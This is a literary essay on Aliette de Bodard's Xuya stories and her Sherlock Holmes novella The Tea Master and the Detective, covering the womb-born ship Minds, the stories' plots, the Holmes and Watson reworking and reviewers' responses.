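# Aliette de Bodard's "The Tea Master and the Detective" and the ship minds of the Xuya stories

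## How the Xuya stories came to have ships born to human mothers, 2007–2017

*The Tea Master and the Detective* is a 2018 science fiction novella by the French-Vietnamese-American writer Aliette de Bodard. It moves Sherlock Holmes into space, with Holmes as Long Chau, an abrasive scholar, and Watson as The Shadow's Child, a spaceship whose mind a human woman carried in her womb. De Bodard had been publishing stories about such ships since 2010.

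They belong to the Xuya universe, her series of mostly standalone stories in which China reaches the Americas before Europe does and Asian empires later spread into space. De Bodard's guide, *The Universe of Xuya*, dates the split from real history to 1411. At the Ming court, the eunuchs, who favour trade, prevail over the Confucian scholars, who want China to turn inwards, and typhoons drive a Chinese fleet north across the Bering Strait to Alaska. The newcomers trade gunpowder to the Mexica (the Aztecs) for jade. When Columbus arrives, the two peoples are strong enough to confine Spain to the Caribbean islands and Florida. Xuya is the Chinese colony on the west coast of North America, later an independent country. Vietnam, under the old name Đại Việt, expels its French and Chinese occupiers around 1820.

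The series began in 2007 with "The Lost Xuyan Bride", which takes place in 2005 and has no spaceships. The earliest stories have heroes of Chinese descent, but de Bodard, whose mother is Vietnamese, later turned to the Vietnamese side of the history. Everything from 2013 onwards draws on Vietnamese culture, and she asks readers not to call it Chinese. Most of the later stories take place in the Đại Việt Empire, a space empire run by scholars and modelled on imperial Vietnam.

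### How a Mind is made

De Bodard calls the artificial intelligences of the series Minds. A mindship is a ship run by a Mind, and the word covers both the vessel and the person. In a 2013 interview with the critic Liz Bourke for Reactor's *Sleeps With Monsters*, de Bodard described a Mind as a hybrid of human and supercomputer. People design it, a woman carries it to term, and it then goes into a structure that engineers have tuned to receive it, usually a ship, though it can be a space station.

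De Bodard's "The Shipmaker" (2010) treats the tuning as a craft. It opens with an engineer, Dac Kien, thinking of her ancestors, who carved jade by whittling a block down until its true nature showed. She believes that ships need the same patience. Nobody can force the sections of a hull together, because the Mind will be as much a part of the ship as the rivets are, so the pregnancy and the construction go on at the same time.

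For the birth, the fullest description is in de Bodard's "The Waiting Stars" (2013). A woman in labour hurries down a pulsing corridor to a cramped room with letters scrolling over the walls, while a physician urges her to be strong for the good of the Empire. She loses a terrible amount of blood. What the physician eases out of her has roughly the shape of a baby, with an oversized head and too many cables and sharp angles. Artificial wombs are available in this future and the Đại Việt do not use them for Minds. They hold that birth makes a special bond between the Mind and her mother, and that the mother has to be awake for it. (The reader gets this explanation at second hand, from a schoolmistress who loathes the practice.)

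The Mind then goes into the heartroom, a chamber deep in the ship. Each of her many arms grips a rack of connectors, and cables and veins cover her head. From there she controls the hull, which is now her body, and takes it through the deep spaces. Mindships cross this region to travel faster than light, but it harms unprotected human minds. The heartroom is also private, and inside it a Mind can alter what visitors perceive and appear to them however she likes.

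A newborn Mind still has to grow up, and her mother lives aboard for the first years to raise her. In "The Waiting Stars", a character remembers a recording of her great-grandmother sitting in a heartroom and telling stories to the ship. The ship tried to copy the words as text on her walls and laughed whenever she got them right.

Minds live through dozens of human generations, as de Bodard told Reactor, which complicates their place in the family tree, though they remain part of it. The Cinnabar Mansions, a ship in "The Waiting Stars", is five centuries old and calls her grown relatives "child". Her age does not fit de Bodard's own chronology, in which Minds first appear in the 21st century and the story takes place in the 22nd. The inconsistency does not harm the story, because what matters there is that she has known everyone's grandparents.

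### Why a pregnancy

De Bodard explained where the idea came from in a question session on the forum r/Fantasy, reported in Reactor's *Aliette de Bodard Talks Endings, Mythology, and Fountain Pens in Reddit AMA* (2020). She started with the idea of a dangerous pregnancy but found it implausible, because childbirth has killed so many people that a far-future society would surely have fixed it. So she had the woman carry a spaceship, whose artificial mind kept the pregnancy dangerous.

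De Bodard had no interest in debating whether an AI could be sentient, so as she developed the ships she assumed they were and asked what society would look like for such beings. She also made them family "rather than employees", because she wanted them to be part of the fabric of society and liked the interplay between very different relatives.

A reader who doubts that a machine could be a person will find little in Xuya to change their mind, since a Mind is partly human from the design stage. De Bodard partly admitted this when she told the same forum that she "did cheat" by having humans conceive and raise the ships, which makes human reactions more plausible in them. Skipping the debate over personhood gave her room for questions that usually come up only after it is settled, such as who owes the ship a visit at New Year, who ranks above whom, and who has to fetch the body.

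Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang*, a 1961 story that she built into a novel in 1969, makes a useful contrast with the Xuya stories. Its heroine, Helva, is born a human baby with fatal disabilities. Technicians enclose her in a metal shell, connect her nerves to machinery and train her as the "brain" of a scout ship, which she runs with a human partner she chooses. The interstellar government pays for all of this, and she works off the debt through her service.

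Helva can calculate her debt and eventually pay it off. A mindship also has obligations to her family, but nobody keeps count of them, and fulfilling them wouldn't stop her being somebody's aunt. McCaffrey puts a human child inside a machine and hides her there, while de Bodard has a human mother give birth to a machine in front of witnesses. De Bodard may not have had Helva in mind, since the influences she listed in 2020 include Ursula K. Le Guin, Terry Pratchett and a book of Vietnamese fairy tales, but not McCaffrey.

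### Mothers and a brother, 2010–2012

De Bodard counts "The Shipmaker" as the first of the mindship sequence. It was also her first story with Vietnamese characters, who are immigrants in a Chinese-dominated society, and it won the British Science Fiction Association's award for short fiction. De Bodard, a railway signalling engineer, told Reactor that she drew Dac Kien's team and its meetings about last-minute adjustments from working life. The adjustments are urgent because the birth-mother, a Mexica woman named Zoquitl, arrives early, and her Mind will be born whether or not the ship is finished. De Bodard had been looking for a dangerous pregnancy, and this one is dangerous partly because of the project's schedule. The French title, "La Mère des Nefs", means "mother of ships" and could refer to either Zoquitl or Dac Kien.

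The companion piece, "Shipbirth" (2011), is set among the Mexica and follows a birth that has gone wrong. The central figure, Acoimi, comes aboard to deal with the mother. De Bodard's author's notes explain that people in this society can change gender so easily that Acoimi casually suggests it to the midwife. Since anyone can leave womanhood, taking the risk of bearing a Mind looks less like a biological fate and more like a job that the society still needs someone to do.

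In another post on the story, de Bodard explains that Aztec medicine placed three entities in the body. One of them, the *tonalli* or life-force, could leave after a fright or a spell, and the person might then become catatonic. (She apologised for having put it in the heart instead of the head, a mistake she noticed only after the magazine had gone to the printers.) The idea suits a story about a mother who has survived a birth in body only. Ken Liu (2012), in *Three More Nebula Nominees*, admired the story for not putting its protagonist in a neat category. De Bodard cheerfully reported that another reviewer found it incomprehensible. She had planned a third story from the point of view of American shipbuilders but shelved it, saying that her inner Westerner had become harder to channel.

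"Ship's Brother" (2012) shows the birth of a Mind from within the family. A mother speaks to her human son, who was a child when she gave birth to the Mind and has never managed to like his sister. In this society a woman has a duty to bear a Mind after an ordinary child, and she can lose her sanity giving birth to it. The boy learned both facts at once because he was present at the birth. He has an elder child's usual jealousy and a good reason for it, though he knows what a brother ought to feel. Kinship doesn't protect the ship from his resentment, and it prevents him from simply avoiding her as he could a piece of naval equipment.

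### The ancestress of Prosper Station

In *On a Red Station, Drifting* (2012), de Bodard gave a Mind a household to run. She had been reading *Dream of Red Mansions*, the classic Chinese novel that shows wars and upheavals through the women of one great house, and she told Reactor that she wanted that domestic scale in a space station. She was proud that no one in the story draws a gun. Instead, a banquet causes a good deal of harm. According to Locus's interview *Aliette de Bodard*, the first draft drew on imperial Vietnam and baffled her critique group, so she had to streamline the story for outsiders.

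The Honoured Ancestress is the Mind that runs Prosper Station, and almost everyone aboard belongs to her family. Lê Thi Quyen, who manages the station while her husband is away at war, has to cope with the Ancestress's worsening faults and an unwelcome relative at the same time. The relative, Linh, is a magistrate who fled her planet after criticising the Emperor's conduct of the war. Quyen eventually finds a repair that restores the Ancestress's functions but erases many of her memories.

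That is an awful trade-off for a family. By wiping some old records to save the life support, Quyen has done her job as station manager, but she has also taken away part of her elder's life for the good of everyone who depends on her.

The novella also has a second kind of ancestor, the mem-implant, which is an implanted simulation of a forebear's personality that advises the descendant who carries it. Families on Prosper treat the number of implants a person has as a measure of worth, and those who fail their examinations tend to become the "lesser partner" in a marriage. The family nurses its ailing Mind, but it can also make its living members feel that there is no way out. Quyen's brother-in-law Hieu sells his implants to pay for a life elsewhere with his lover. Linh exposes his plan to leave in a poem she writes to hurt Quyen at the banquet, and he tries to kill himself out of shame.

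### A culture that will not see a great-aunt

"The Waiting Stars" won a Nebula, the award of the American science fiction writers' association. In it, people encounter the ships' kinship with humans and find it obscene. De Bodard tells it in two strands that seem barely related until late in the story.

In the first, a young woman called Lan Nhen flies into a graveyard of crippled mindships that the Galactic Federation, a Western-descended power, keeps as war trophies. She is looking for The Turtle's Citadel, whom the Galactics shot down thirty years before. The ship is literally her great-aunt, born to Lan Nhen's great-grandmother, and Lan Nhen grew up with the ship's image on the ancestral altar. She thinks no filial daughter would leave a relative to rust in a foreign cemetery, and if she can't revive the ship, she means to bring the body home for a proper funeral. Her cousin Cuc comes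 to handle the technical work, and The Cinnabar Mansions, a ship who is great-great-aunt to them both, carries them there. The rest of the family finds out and assumes that the old ship talked them into it.

The second strand takes place on Prime, the Federation's capital, where Catherine is growing up in an Institution for Đại Việt girls whom the Galactics say they have rescued. None of the girls remembers anything from before. The schoolmistress, known as Matron, shows them the recording of the birth, up to the last shot of the mother, who drools and stares at nothing while her hands jerk. Matron tells the girls that they have escaped this, and that they would have been "brood mares for abominations".

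Catherine's friend Johanna insists that the film is a fake. Catherine thinks it is real, and de Bodard gives the reader no reason to disagree with her. The Galactics' evidence about what mothers suffer in bearing Minds agrees with de Bodard's earlier stories.

The girls grow up and apply for work in space, but the authorities reject them all. Catherine gets a job writing news copy and moves in with Jason, a kind young clerk at the board that manages the refugees. Johanna kills herself. When Catherine confronts Jason, he admits the board erased the girls' memories. He says it had to, because the girls whose memories it left intact kept killing themselves.

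Aboard The Turtle's Citadel, meanwhile, Lan Nhen finds Galactic machinery piled over the Mind, and Cuc works out that it is beaming the ship's thoughts to Prime. The same is happening on nearly every wreck in the graveyard. The Galactics have given the Minds human bodies, though Cuc supposes they are using them as computers or as a source of power. Catherine is The Turtle's Citadel, in her second life on Prime. In her first, she understood what had happened to her and cut her veins. Johanna, another ship, is about to start her third life, as a small child in the Institution with no memory of the other two.

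The Galactics accept that a Mind is a person. The church behind the rescues holds every life sacred, even an insect's, and Jason is shocked when Catherine says it would have been kinder to kill those it rescued. But the Galactics cannot accept that the person is a ship, or that the people who call her great-aunt have any claim on her. They save her life by cutting away everything that made her a relative, and then are puzzled that she does not want that life. De Bodard had declined to argue over whether AIs are sentient, and here she shows that the answer might settle little, because a captor can accept that a Mind is a person and still do this to her.

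The objection about the mothers still stands. Before her death, Johanna says only that a life with their real parents might not have been so bad "in return for the rest", meaning being loved and fitting in. She is guessing, and at that point she believes that she would have been the one giving birth. De Bodard never lets the woman in the recording speak for herself, and a reader could fairly conclude that the Đại Việt ask too much of her.

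Lan Nhen and Cuc cut the broadcast and call to their great-aunt, who hears them. She first remembers the size of her real body, then generations of children running their hands along her corridors and mothers keeping her company in the heartroom at New Year. She goes, though it hurts. She will have aunts, uncles and many children around her, but she will never again have the privacy she had with Jason. Đại Việt society insists on knowing one's place and would have no room for him. She expects to be terribly lonely even though she will never be alone. She keeps the name Catherine, though she knows it is a lie. De Bodard told Reactor years later that she likes endings with both a gain and a loss, and this one leaves the reader unsure how to weigh the two.

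### Mourning and war, 2015–2017

A Mind lives so long that most of her family will die before she does, beginning with her mother. "Three Cups of Grief, by Starlight" (2015) is about the death of one such mother, a scientist whose research was to secure the empire's food supply. De Bodard built the story around three kinds of tea and three mourners. The first mourner is the scientist's human son, Quang Tu, an official. He sits alone after a funeral that drew a hundred thousand onlookers and feels that none of them knew her. De Bodard's notes to the story explain its mourning customs: forty-nine days for the soul to pass through Hell and be reborn, a ceremony at a hundred days for the end of tears, and three years of mourning for a parent. An imperial official had to take leave from his post for those three years, which could ruin his career, and there are many historical tales of men who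 tried to avoid it.

The son also resents losing his mother's mem-implants, which hold a copy of her. They would ordinarily have passed to him, but the state gives them to the researcher who will continue her work. The last of the three mourners is his sister, the mindship The Tiger in the Banyan, who has far more time to grieve for their mother than he does. Three years, a large part of a human career, are almost nothing to her, and when they end she still has her brother's death ahead of her.

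*The Citadel of Weeping Pearls*, which appeared in a magazine later in 2015 and as a book in 2017, returns the ships to war. In Carl Slaughter's summary, the Đại Việt Empire faces an enemy that can turn the empire's own mindships against it. The ships in these stories have mothers, brothers and great-nieces, so an officer who has to fire on a captured ship may be firing on a relative, and may well have run through her corridors as a child.

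## The 2018 novella: the case, the detective and the damaged ship

*The Tea Master and the Detective* opens after the fighting has ended, when The Shadow's Child, a ship who used to carry troops, is short of money. She lives in the Scattered Pearls Belt, a provincial group of ring habitats and orbitals, and works as a brewer of serenity, making mind-altering teas called blends for one client at a time. Most of her clients are about to travel through deep spaces and want help bearing it.

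### A client who wants a corpse

The first scene, which the ebook seller StoryBundle reprints in *The Tea Master and the Detective*, is a consultation in the ship's office. The client wears a once-expensive tunic, now patched, with a pattern at least five years out of date. Her accent is from the Inner Habitats, a more desirable place to live than the Belt. She gives her name as Long Chau, "Dragon Pearl", which the ship assumes she chose herself, and not very subtly.

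Most travellers ask for oblivion, but Long Chau wants to be able to think. With her permission, the ship sends bots, tiny robots, up her face. Two settle at the corners of her eyes, two at the edges of her lips and a crowd in her hair, and she doesn't flinch. Within a couple of heartbeats, the ship has readings showing that she is full of drugs no doctor prescribed. Her brain responds too slowly to small stimuli and wildly to anything past a certain threshold. She is happy with this because the drugs make her faster and more focused, but they do so only within a narrow range, and deep spaces lie well outside it.

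The Shadow's Child suggests she may not be the right person to help, then remembers she can't afford to lose a customer. But a blend taken on top of all those drugs needs watching, and bots would react too slowly because time runs differently in deep spaces. So she offers to come along, at a high price. Long Chau remarks that she hadn't expected the ship to want to go back there after what happened to her.

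A stranger couldn't easily have looked this up. Long Chau says she noticed the ship hesitating. If The Shadow's Child had only been deciding whether to put up with a difficult customer, she would have slowed down once, when she made the decision. She kept slowing down afterwards, so something else about the job was bothering her. Each pause lasted a fraction of a heartbeat, too short for a human to notice. The deduction is good, but Long Chau takes it too far. The pauses show that the ship dreads deep spaces, but not that anything happened to her there. Long Chau may well be guessing that part and letting the ship's distress confirm it.

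Only then does the ship ask what her client hopes to find. The answer is a corpse.

### The wreck and the Sisterhood

Long Chau wants to study what deep spaces do to dead flesh, so any corpse will do. The two of them go to a five-year-old wreck and bring back the body of a middle-aged woman. A passage that a reader quotes on the Goodreads page for *The Tea Master and the Detective* describes her as squeezed into improbable angles. Her shadow skin, which protects against ordinary vacuum but not against deep spaces, streams from her in long dark tatters like hair. Long Chau sees that she has been dead for only about a year, so whatever wrecked the ship didn't kill her.

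A magistrate takes the case, but Long Chau, who now turns out to be a consulting detective, is confident she can do better. The dead woman, Hai Anh, belonged to the Sisterhood, a union of working women led by Grandmother Quay. Suspicion falls on Quay and on a mindship called The Sorrows of Four Gentlemen.

Meanwhile, The Shadow's Child investigates her client, Long Chau. Long Chau has deduced the worst event of the ship's life from her pauses, and the ship knows almost nothing about Long Chau in return. Long Chau observes and deduces, while the ship searches through records, a method that Criminal Element's *The Tea Master and the Detective by Aliette de Bodard* calls "brute force data mining". For a while, it seems Long Chau might have been involved in the affair.

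Then Long Chau stows away on The Sorrows of Four Gentlemen, who enters deep spaces and breaks down there. The Shadow's Child has already been back once, for the corpse, with a paying client and a plan. Now she has to rescue a stranded ship with people aboard, which is nearly what she once was. The rescue reveals that Quay has been taking young women into deep spaces for religious rituals and giving them a cheap herbal blend to help them endure it. The blend made some of them euphoric, and they killed themselves. The authorities arrest Quay.

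Long Chau was once a tutor in a wealthy family. She helped her student escape and build a new identity, which damaged her own reputation. The novella ends with Long Chau and The Shadow's Child agreeing to work on cases together, although de Bodard told one Goodreads reviewer by email that they were more likely to return in cameos.

Another reviewer there found the friendship too quick, and thought a shared sense of morality was hardly a reason to start solving crimes together. It would be a weak reason if they shared only opinions, but both have acted on theirs. Long Chau has given up her reputation for a pupil, and the ship has just returned to the place she fears most for a client she doesn't much like.

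### Whether it was murder

Long Chau suspects murder, but in the solution nobody sets out to kill Hai Anh. The offence looks closer to manslaughter, because Quay gave women a bad drug, took them into deep spaces and carried on after it had gone wrong. According to the cover copy, which also appears on de Bodard's own page for *The Tea Master and the Detective*, the corpse "turns out to have been murdered", and several reviewers repeat this. Publishers Weekly's *The Tea Master and the Detective* (2018) refers more carefully to the "murky truth" about the body, which fits the ending better.

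One reader on NetGalley's page for *The Tea Master and the Detective* couldn't see why the community would send another woman, Tuyet, into the same situation as Hai Anh. The decision makes more sense if Quay believes in the rituals than if Quay is a murderer, since a killer who had got away with it would have every reason to leave Tuyet at home. In a review titled *The Tea Master and the Detective*, illegible_scribble (2019) reads the book as a critique of the absolute self-assurance that comes with fanaticism. Someone that certain can treat a death as a misfortune and go ahead with the next ceremony.

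The solution also gives The Shadow's Child a larger role than transporting the detective, because the women died of bad tea and she knows about tea. In the opening scene she examines her client, asks an awkward question about the drugs and refuses to let her drink the blend unsupervised, all of which Quay leaves out. She tells herself that what customers do with her blends is none of her business, but she has already agreed to follow one of them into deep spaces.

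### What the ambush did to her

The Shadow's Child is more than a century old. She remembers a lieutenant from a hundred years ago, before anyone had developed the brews, who spent every dive into deep spaces curled up on the bed, whimpering. She has since lived through a war, an uprising and a famine. During the Ten Thousand Flags uprising, an ambush killed her entire crew and left her damaged and trapped in deep spaces.

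Long Chau's remark brings the memory back, and for a moment the ship loses her sense of the comfortable void outside the Belt. The stars shift and contort, and the bodies of her crew litter her corridors. The temperature is wrong. Something grinds against her hull with a noise like a lament, her sensors go dark one after another, and she hears herself screaming.

De Bodard gives The Shadow's Child symptoms familiar from stories about human veterans, such as sudden flashbacks and a dread of going back. Unlike a human soldier, though, she can't leave the place where her friends died, because the attack happened inside her and she still has the corridors. She experiences her failing sensors as a gradual loss of sight and touch, and pressure on the hull as pressure on her skin.

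The injury also took away her usual livelihood. Mindships normally earn money by carrying people and goods through deep spaces, which, as Bourke notes in *Liz Bourke Reviews The Tea Master and the Detective*, a ship who can't face deep spaces can no longer do. Brewing teas lets her keep helping people make the crossing while she stays behind. The work suits her because she has long experience of what deep spaces do to passengers and can read a client's brain while the client sits in a chair. But the teas are made for humans and don't help her.

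The ship seems to expect other people's troubles to resemble her own. When Long Chau first mentions an "annoying side effect", the ship asks whether she means anxiety or a traumatic reaction, and Long Chau says it's just fuzziness. In a later exchange about the drugs, which Criminal Element quotes, Long Chau agrees that a sympathetic explanation would be neat, apologises for not having one, and says, "I simply need the drugs to function."

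A Goodreads reviewer who liked the book found the ship too neurotic on rereading. She frets about money, deep spaces and Long Chau, and the reviewer wanted a ship who had crossed space for generations to cope better. The reviewer has a point, as she worries a good deal even in the first few pages. But she is very competent at her work, and her anxiety about the rent is understandable because she can't do the one thing her body was built for.

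### Having someone aboard

De Bodard told the r/Fantasy forum that her favourite scene in the novella is the one where Long Chau comes aboard. Reactor reports that she gave it as an example of why ships are fun to write, because they think differently from humans and have a completely different kind of body, which lets her play with their perceptions.

The scene reverses the arrangement in the office. There, the ship's real body is far away, and she appears as an avatar, a large projection of metal and optics that takes up most of the room and keeps shifting to show the hull from different angles. She touches things through her bots. Long Chau looks at the avatar from across the room, as she would look at anyone, and could get up and leave.

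When Long Chau is aboard, she is walking around inside the person she is talking to. She can't see the ship as a whole from there, while the ship can watch her without looking from any one place. The door Long Chau comes through, the floor under her feet and the air she breathes are all parts of The Shadow's Child, who can feel any change in them. Readers already know what it was like for the ship when the people in her corridors were dead. Now she has a living person aboard, whom she has promised to keep alive.

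Even with this closeness, the ship can't fully read Long Chau. In the office, the ship looks at the knot of electrical impulses in her client's brain, but despite her computing power she can't hold it in her thoughts or fully analyse it. She recognises its general pattern because she has seen many others, as an experienced nurse might. Long Chau has no sensors, yet she learns more by noticing a pause. Both can pick up signs that the other would rather keep private and still misread them.

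Bourke describes the ship as "at once very human and subtly alien", someone who reacts as a human would, but not always. For example, she counts time in human heartbeats because she deals with humans, but she can sort a mass of medical data in less time than her bots take to climb down from a client's head. A hesitation of a fraction of a heartbeat may therefore be quite long by her standards.

### Rent, clients and other ships

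The characters in the novella take it for granted that The Shadow's Child is a person. She works from an office, sets her own terms and has a reputation for good work, though it has brought her few clients. She has trouble paying her rent. Her body is a ship in space and needs no housing, so the rent is presumably for the office, where her avatar can meet clients among humans.

The Shadow's Child is free to refuse clients, but she can't afford to. Unlike McCaffrey's Helva, she has no debt to work off, but she also has no navy or shipping line to look after her. She is in the position of a discharged soldier with a small business, and she takes on Long Chau because she needs the money.

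Humans treat The Shadow's Child with respect and some fear. She is used to lowered eyes, and to awkwardness from people who have met few ships outside the passenger trade. Older shipminds put humans at ease by projecting themselves as something small that hovers at a person's shoulder like a pet or a toy. The Shadow's Child could do the same but refuses. After all she has been through, she is "done with diminishing herself to spare the feelings of others". Ships in the Belt evidently have manners and fashions, and can choose to be rude. She also uses her size as a defence. When Long Chau mentions deep spaces, The Shadow's Child swells to her full extent to make her back away, but Long Chau stays in her chair.

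She also spends time with other shipminds. In a scene that several readers remembered, two shipminds visit each other over a table of virtual food, which lets them enjoy the memory of old feasts and old friends. Neither needs to eat, but they share a meal because that's what friends do. One Goodreads reviewer pointed out that nobody ever sees the starship Enterprise's computer having dinner with other ships' computers.

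### Where her family is

In the earlier stories, a ship's place in society came from her relatives. The Shadow's Child has relatives, but they are hard to find in the book. One reader on Apple's page for *The Tea Master and the Detective* noticed that she mentions being born and having living people as family, but couldn't work out from this what a mindship was. Another noticed that she has a biological mother, who brought her into the ship. Dear Author's *The Tea Master and the Detective by Aliette de Bodard*, by a reviewer who already knew *On a Red Station, Drifting*, has no complaints about the book but notes that the family dynamics of womb-born ships were "barely hinted at". A NetGalley reader writes that most mindships belong to illustrious families, while The Shadow's Child is alone.

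So kinship is mostly absent from the novella. The ship's relatives don't pay her rent or come to dinner, and none of them takes part in the rescue. In "The Waiting Stars", a great-niece flies into enemy territory to bring her ship home, while in the novella the ship rescues someone who isn't related to her.

The families that do matter to the plot offer little comfort. Hai Anh belonged to a Sisterhood headed by a Grandmother, and its promise of kinship led her into deep spaces on a cheap drug. Long Chau lost her standing by helping a girl escape a wealthy household. De Bodard had already shown on Prosper Station how a family can trap its members, and in this book the people who behave best towards one another are a tutor and her pupil, and a brewer and her client. These are professional relationships with fees and duties, and in both somebody does far more than the job requires.

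The Shadow's Child is also the strongest evidence in the series so far that a Mind can be a person without her family around her. Her work, her friends and her temper make her one. Her life is harder than that of the Honoured Ancestress, who had a whole station of descendants to look after her, but nobody on the Belt can decide to erase her memories for the good of the family.

### The shadow on the wall

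The Shadow's Child takes her name from a fairy tale, as de Bodard explained on the r/Fantasy forum. While a man is away at war, his wife comforts their frightened child by making a shadow on the wall and saying it's his father. When the man comes home, the child says his real father comes at night, and the man concludes that his wife has a lover. De Bodard adds only that it didn't end well. In the best-known Vietnamese version, which Nguyễn Dữ wrote down in the sixteenth century, the wife drowns herself, and her husband learns the truth when lamplight casts his shadow and the child points to it.

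The name The Shadow's Child suits a ship whose family is mostly out of sight. It makes her the child in a household broken by war, with a shadow on the wall in place of a parent. It also suits someone who goes among humans as a projected image. The mother in the tale made her shadow to soothe a child, and the older shipminds do something similar when they turn themselves into toys. The Shadow's Child, by contrast, is a real person projecting an image of what she is actually like.

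The tale fits the detective plot well, though de Bodard doesn't connect them. The child in it tells the truth as he knows it. His father draws a conclusion from this that would seem sound to most people, and destroys an innocent woman. The Shadow's Child could easily make the same mistake, since the records she finds show that Long Chau was a disgraced tutor whose pupil went missing, which makes her look guilty. She hears Long Chau's explanation only after the rescue, so when she goes back into deep spaces, she is risking herself for a woman she has not yet been able to clear.

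## Holmes and Watson in a Vietnamese-inspired empire: the reworking and its reception, 2018–2019

De Bodard's page for the novella describes it as "very loosely inspired by A Study in Scarlet". She drops the murder plot of Arthur Conan Doyle's 1887 novel, the first about Sherlock Holmes, but keeps much of its first two chapters, in which an army doctor in poor health meets a man who knows more about him than he has been told.

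### The veteran

Doyle's John Watson serves in the second Afghan war as an army surgeon. A bullet shatters his shoulder at the battle of Maiwand, and typhoid nearly kills him in hospital. The army ships him home with nine months to recover and eleven shillings and sixpence a day. He has no family in England and spends more than he should. He is looking for cheaper rooms when an acquaintance, Stamford, mentions a man who wants someone to share the rent.

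Like Watson, The Shadow's Child has a war injury, a discharge and too little money, but de Bodard has changed the war. Watson belonged to an army that had invaded another country, and he remembers the other side as "murderous Ghazis". The ship was injured during an uprising inside her own empire, so she had no safe home to go back to.

The novella's Watson also ranks lower than Doyle's. In her *MIRcon GoH speech* (2014), de Bodard described the China of her series as a culture in which war is a disgrace and soldiers are always inferior to scholars, and the Đại Việt Empire ranks people in much the same way. Doyle's Watson, an officer with a medical degree, can see Holmes as an equal or even look down on him slightly, since Holmes has no degree and no profession that Watson can identify. In the novella, the Holmes figure, Long Chau, is a scholar and the Watson figure is a former troop carrier,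 so Long Chau ranks higher, though her patched tunic suggests how far she has fallen.

### The first meeting

Before he introduces the two men, Stamford warns Watson that Holmes beats corpses in the dissecting room with a stick to find out whether bruises can form after death. Long Chau's interest in what deep spaces do to dead flesh closely resembles this. Doyle uses Stamford's gossip to show what sort of man Holmes is, while de Bodard gets her whole plot from the detective's curiosity, because there is no case until Long Chau goes looking for a body.

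Holmes shakes Watson's hand and says that Watson has been in Afghanistan. Weeks later he explains that Watson looked like a doctor, carried himself like a soldier, had a dark face but fair wrists, and held his left arm stiffly. To identify Afghanistan, Holmes also had to know where the British army had been fighting. Long Chau can't look for physical signs like these because the ship is in the office only as a projection, so she has to work from the length of the ship's pauses.

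De Bodard keeps Holmes's best-known trick, deducing a person's history, but makes it painful for the person being read. Watson is astonished and rather pleased by it and walks home wanting to know more, whereas The Shadow's Child relives the deaths of her crew while Long Chau sits smiling.

She also makes the Holmes character the client. At Baker Street, clients come to Holmes, and Watson retires to his bedroom while they talk. In the novella, Holmes comes to Watson's office and hires Watson for a fee.

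### The drugs

Holmes's cocaine habit first appears in the second novel, *The Sign of the Four* (1890). In the first, Watson sees him lie on the sofa for days with a vacant look and suspects narcotics, but dismisses the idea because Holmes lives so temperately. Long Chau takes her drugs in order to work, whereas the later Holmes takes cocaine when he is bored between cases. She is closer to the Holmes whom Stamford half-jokingly describes, who would give a friend a pinch of some new vegetable alkaloid to see what it did and would take it himself just as readily.

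In the conversation about drugs that Criminal Element quotes, the ship objects that Long Chau makes life look neat by deducing so much from scraps. Long Chau replies that the world is "chaotic and without sense", and that people can sometimes straighten things out, but only in the smallest of spheres. Doyle's Holmes can deduce because he believes nearly the opposite, that the world is orderly. In a magazine article that Watson reads, he calls all life "a great chain", so that a logician could infer the Atlantic from a drop of water. Long Chau seems to deduce for the relief of briefly putting a small part of the world in order.

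### Watson's side of it

Doyle presents his novel as a reprint from Watson's reminiscences. Watson writes in the first person and, because he is looking back, can be amused by his first impressions. De Bodard tells the novella in the third person but keeps to the point of view of the ship, who doesn't know how things will turn out. Ana Grilo, reviewing the book for Kirkus (2018), placed it in a tradition of retellings from Watson's perspective and noticed the ship's attraction to Long Chau as well as her fear.

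Holmes irritates Doyle's Watson too. Watson calls the magazine article "ineffable twaddle" before he learns that Holmes wrote it, and then decides that Holmes is very conceited. But minutes later Holmes identifies a stranger in the street as a retired sergeant of Marines. The man confirms it, and Watson is won over, apart from a brief suspicion that the two of them staged it. Amal El-Mohtar, in a New York Times column of April 2018 reprinted in part on de Bodard's page, observes that the ship's dislike of Long Chau is "sustained and justified". Long Chau has hurt the ship, hidden her own profession from her and left records that look bad. Her correct deductions about a corpse don't make up for this, so she has to earn the ship's friendship by her conduct.

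Watson investigates Holmes by listing what he does and doesn't know, from chemistry (profound) to astronomy (nil), and then throws the list into the fire. The Shadow's Child is much better at this, and several reviewers liked that. The reviewer at Dear Author, who had always felt sorry for Watson, was glad not to have to search for hints that this Watson was clever. The blogger RogerBW (2019) called her "useful rather than blundering".

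Making Watson a ship also makes Holmes dependent on her. Doyle's pair take a hansom cab to their first crime scene, and Watson comes because he has nothing better to do. In the novella, Watson also provides the transport, and when Long Chau goes into deep spaces aboard another ship, Watson has to fetch her.

Reviewers wrote less about the change of sex. The women in Doyle's opening chapters are a landlady and two callers. De Bodard's detective, narrator, victim, culprit and runaway pupil are all female, so neither lead is unusual for being a woman or has to justify it. Long Chau is both brilliant and rude, which novelists have more often allowed men to be, and Bourke found her "peculiarly sympathetic, even in her abrasiveness".

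Readers disagreed about how much of Holmes remains in the novella. The Dear Author reviewer said they might not have recognised Long Chau as Holmes without the advertising. Alpennia's *Book Review* (2019) counts the novella among several Holmes reworkings so good that they hardly need the framework. According to the book blog The Frumious Consortium (2019), the parallel is unmistakable by a third of the way through, when Long Chau calls herself a consulting detective, and she owes at least as much to recent screen versions of Holmes as to Doyle. These views are compatible, because the borrowing is heaviest in the first meeting and thins out once the investigation starts.

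### How far "postcolonial" fits

Critics may call a story postcolonial because it deals with the aftermath of colonial rule, or because it takes a kind of story that colonisers told and retells it from elsewhere. Technoccult's *The Post-Colonial Space Opera Of Aliette de Bodard* (2013) tentatively applies the word to three earlier stories, including "Immersion", which uses augmented reality to examine cultural imperialism. De Bodard used "postcolonial" for *In the Vanishers' Palace*, her other retelling of 2018, a "Beauty and the Beast" in which humans and spirits struggle to survive in a world their former masters ruined.

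*The Tea Master and the Detective* is not about colonial rule in this way. De Bodard's chronology places it in a region where the Western-descended Galactics press against a diminished Asian empire, but they have no part in the case. The label fits her reworking of Doyle and space opera better.

In the 2014 speech she recalled reading classic science fiction and feeling like "the alien rather than the coloniser". She went further in a speech in Milan, *History, Erasure and the Stories that Need to be Told* (2015), about the people whom written history leaves out. She was researching colonial Vietnam at the time, and some of the French histories, even recent ones, still presented the empire as benevolent and its loss as something to mourn. She also described the thousands of Vietnamese whom France press-ganged into making munitions during the Second World War and afterwards hired out as indentured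 labour. The last of them went home seven years after the war ended, having spent thirteen years in France.

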